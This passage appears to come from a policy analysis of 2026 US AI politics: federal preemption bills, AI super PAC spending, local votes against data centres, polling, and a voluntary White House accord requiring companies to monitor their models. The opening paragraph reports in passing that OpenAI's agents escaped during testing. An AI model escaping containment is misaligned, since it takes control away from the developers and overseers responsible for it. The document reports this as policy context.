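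The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would require incident reports and independent audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before any release. But the government would bear the burden of proof, which Stuart Russell proposes placing on developers.

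After the election, Trahan proposed turning the preemption clause into a "floor", under which stricter state laws would survive. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents, ordinary preemption would replace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one. A floor would replace only California's, because New York's is stricter than the federal deadline.

If federal law set only a minimum standard, companies would still face different rules in different states. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, said a harmonised national approach was what mattered (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, which would leave the states less reason to differ. Fiefia, a Republican state legislator,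 objected to freezing state law at all, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". With a federal minimum, someone would also have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more kinds of incident.

### How much the AI groups spent

Two networks of political groups tried to influence who would write these laws. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First wants stricter safeguards and draws much of its support from Anthropic. Gage says Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First says it spent more than $63 million.

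Other counts are lower. Gage uses a tracker run by Transformer, which relies on reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker, Tech Influence Watch.

| Where the figure appears | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future and Public First together | At least $117 million |
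| Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests | $79 million |
| Gage | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November | $72.3 million |

An independent expenditure is money a group spends, without coordinating with a campaign, to urge people to vote for or against a named candidate. The FEC's figures leave out state elections, such as the race for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for the winner, Byron Donalds. They also leave out spending on offices, staff and most advertisements that promote a policy without asking for a vote. Grants also make the groups' totals harder to compare. Public First gave $3 million to another super PAC that supported Scott Wiener for Congress, so the same money may appear in both Public First's total and the other group's spending.

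These known items account for only part of the $45 million gap between the highest and lowest totals. The real gap is wider, because the lowest total also includes groups outside the two networks. Figures differ even for a single contest, South Carolina's Senate race, where Gage found $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network on the federal record and $4.8 million in press reports.

Both networks were small beside Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times their combined total.

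### Donors without names

Public First campaigns for openness from AI companies but keeps some of its own donors secret. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that the group's non-profit arm had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. When a non-profit gives to a super PAC, the public may see only the non-profit's name. Anthropic had barred the use of its first gift of $20 million to influence federal elections, so Transformer concluded that the $5.5 million came from other donors.

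Anthropic's condition also limits its influence less than it seems to. If its gift pays for research and lobbying, other donors' money can be spent on elections.

Leading the Future named the donors to its super PACs, but it also funds Build American AI, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 directly to Public First's super PACs, told Transformer that Public First's use of a non-profit seemed "pretty standard". The practice is standard in Washington, but that is a weak defence for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue. The criticism is more credible because Transformer's main funder belongs to the extinction-risk camp.

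### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future had defeated a prominent author of AI laws, which could frighten other legislators. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Leading the Future had therefore spent a great deal on the race without gaining an ally in the seat.

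It also angered potential supporters. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after the company's staff protested. The investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. New groups formed to attack candidates close to the industry. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, takes money from AI workers and teachers' unions.

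Leading the Future then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis published days before the general election, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### What the results can prove

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 had won when NDTV Profit published the figures, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had a much higher win rate, but many of its candidates had safe seats. For example, a group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 40% chance would expect about 41 winners even if its advertisements changed no votes.

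Public First's results followed party lines. Gage records wins for the Democrats the group backed, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an advocate of Colorado's AI law, and losses for most of the Republicans. Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, could claim that all ten people they targeted in the general election lost. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The two groups' lists have 11 entries in total because both include the Ohio senator Jon Husted.

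Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any group that attacked Republicans in close races would have looked effective. Those gains also make it hard to blame Leading the Future for Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina, although the group backed her more heavily than any other general-election candidate and Trump had won the state by 18 points. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", but Democrats also won unlikely races in which AI money played little part.

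Winning candidates may not do what their backers want. Donalds endorsed state AI laws that Leading the Future's donors oppose. The group also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored a bill to require an off switch for AI systems and now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety.

A better test of influence would be how members vote on bills that would hurt their backers. Spending can also affect bills that never reach a vote, because legislators may avoid a subject that could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Such avoidance mainly helps the light-touch side. However, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members would now fear the voters more than the industry's money.

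### Data centres and precaution by local vote

Voters decided directly on 41 local data centre measures in ten states, and 40 went against the industry, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Voters there rejected a rule requiring public hearings before approval of large industrial projects, but did not vote for a data centre itself, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

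Other trackers listed up to 46 measures, partly because their criteria for including questions differed. A second tracker, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, listed 13 measures that would have permitted data centres, 11 of which looked set to fail. That implies two small successes for the industry, which hardly change the overall result.

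The measures ranged from full bans on data centres to votes that only advised officials to act. Urbana and Hubbard, in Ohio, banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote. Four other Ohio towns banned only those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). One Kansas measure banned for ten years any centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026).

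Many of these bans resemble the strong version of the precautionary principle, since they forbid a project before anyone has shown that it would do harm. Some go further, because even a developer that could prove its project harmless could not get permission. A town that refuses a data centre may lose jobs and property-tax revenue, but it gives up relatively little, because it would bear most of the noise and local pollution while the benefits of AI went elsewhere.

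The bans offer weak protection against advanced AI, because a developer can build in another town and train an equally capable model. Even a 25-megawatt site can run roughly 18,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could train a model above California's 10^26 FLOP threshold in a little over five months. Tom's Hardware reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. State-wide moratoriums could do more, especially in Texas, which may account for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium.

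### Power bills, water and fear of AI

The ballots did not record voters' reasons, but campaigners and pollsters asked about them. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. In Ohio, Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University found the same worry about electricity bills in cities, suburbs and farming areas. He said in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that opposition to data centres was part of a broader concern about household costs. Trapnell also lists water, land and noise among voters' complaints.

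Worries about AI itself played some part. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres had come to stand for voters' fear of losing their jobs. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters' views of data centres were connected to their views of AI. The connection does not establish which came first, since people angry about a power bill may come to dislike the technology they blame for it.

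An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result does not separate voters who fear extinction from those who object to noise from data centres. Voters can also call several issues major. In a Marquette University poll of Wisconsin, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, described talk of an "AI election" as wishful thinking and called the vote a referendum on Trump and the economy.

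The evidence suggests that local costs drove most of the opposition and distrust of AI companies strengthened it. Some winning candidates did talk about the larger danger. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, and Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, had called for a ban on superintelligence. Both benefited from the Democratic wave, so their victories do not prove that such warnings win votes.

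### Concern in America and Europe

Europeans do not seem more concerned about AI than Americans, although Europe has the stricter law. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Italy had the same figure, and no country had a higher one. The median across the 25 countries was 34%.

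The EU's own polling is harder to compare because it covered robots and AI at work. In a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 62% of Europeans viewed these technologies in the workplace positively, but 84% thought that AI there needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

Trust in regulators may be a larger difference. In Pew's survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, compared with 37% for the United States. This fits the politics of 2026, when many Americans voted locally to refuse data centres and Europeans argued about how to enforce an existing law.

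American opinion may have hardened since then. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That figure can't be compared directly with Pew's 50%, because Pew surveyed adults in general, not only voters, and let people say they felt equally concerned and excited.

### The White House accord

Trump tried to answer the public's worries without a new law. On 29 September 2026 he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control:

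1. It monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers the kind of failure behind the summer's attack on Hugging Face. The third layer is an outside check, which SB 53 does not require. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor and keep the findings private.

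Each company could also release a model after a bad audit without breaking any rule specific to the accord. The FTC can sue a company that deceives customers about its practices, so a broken public promise might still have legal consequences. But the agency would have to decide to act against companies that had just signed an agreement with the president.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a text acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In October a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. It ordered a report on the risks from AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin.

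### A new Congress and the president's veto

Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. They would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted.

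This arithmetic affects what each side now proposes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto makes this a good moment for a light-touch law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would add disclosures and audits for AI that helps to build better AI, as well as the floor for state laws. She may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes by 1 December.

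Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have gone further with a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill would come much closer to what the precautionary camp demands, but there is no sign of the votes needed to override a veto. Measures on data centres have better prospects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect other customers from the cost of supplying data centres with electricity. OpenAI had already promised, two days after the election, to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure.

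Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and attorney-general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. States may therefore pass stricter laws while Congress is still debating whether to preempt them. Eight attorneys general had already sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. They relied on consumer-protection law instead of waiting for an AI statute.
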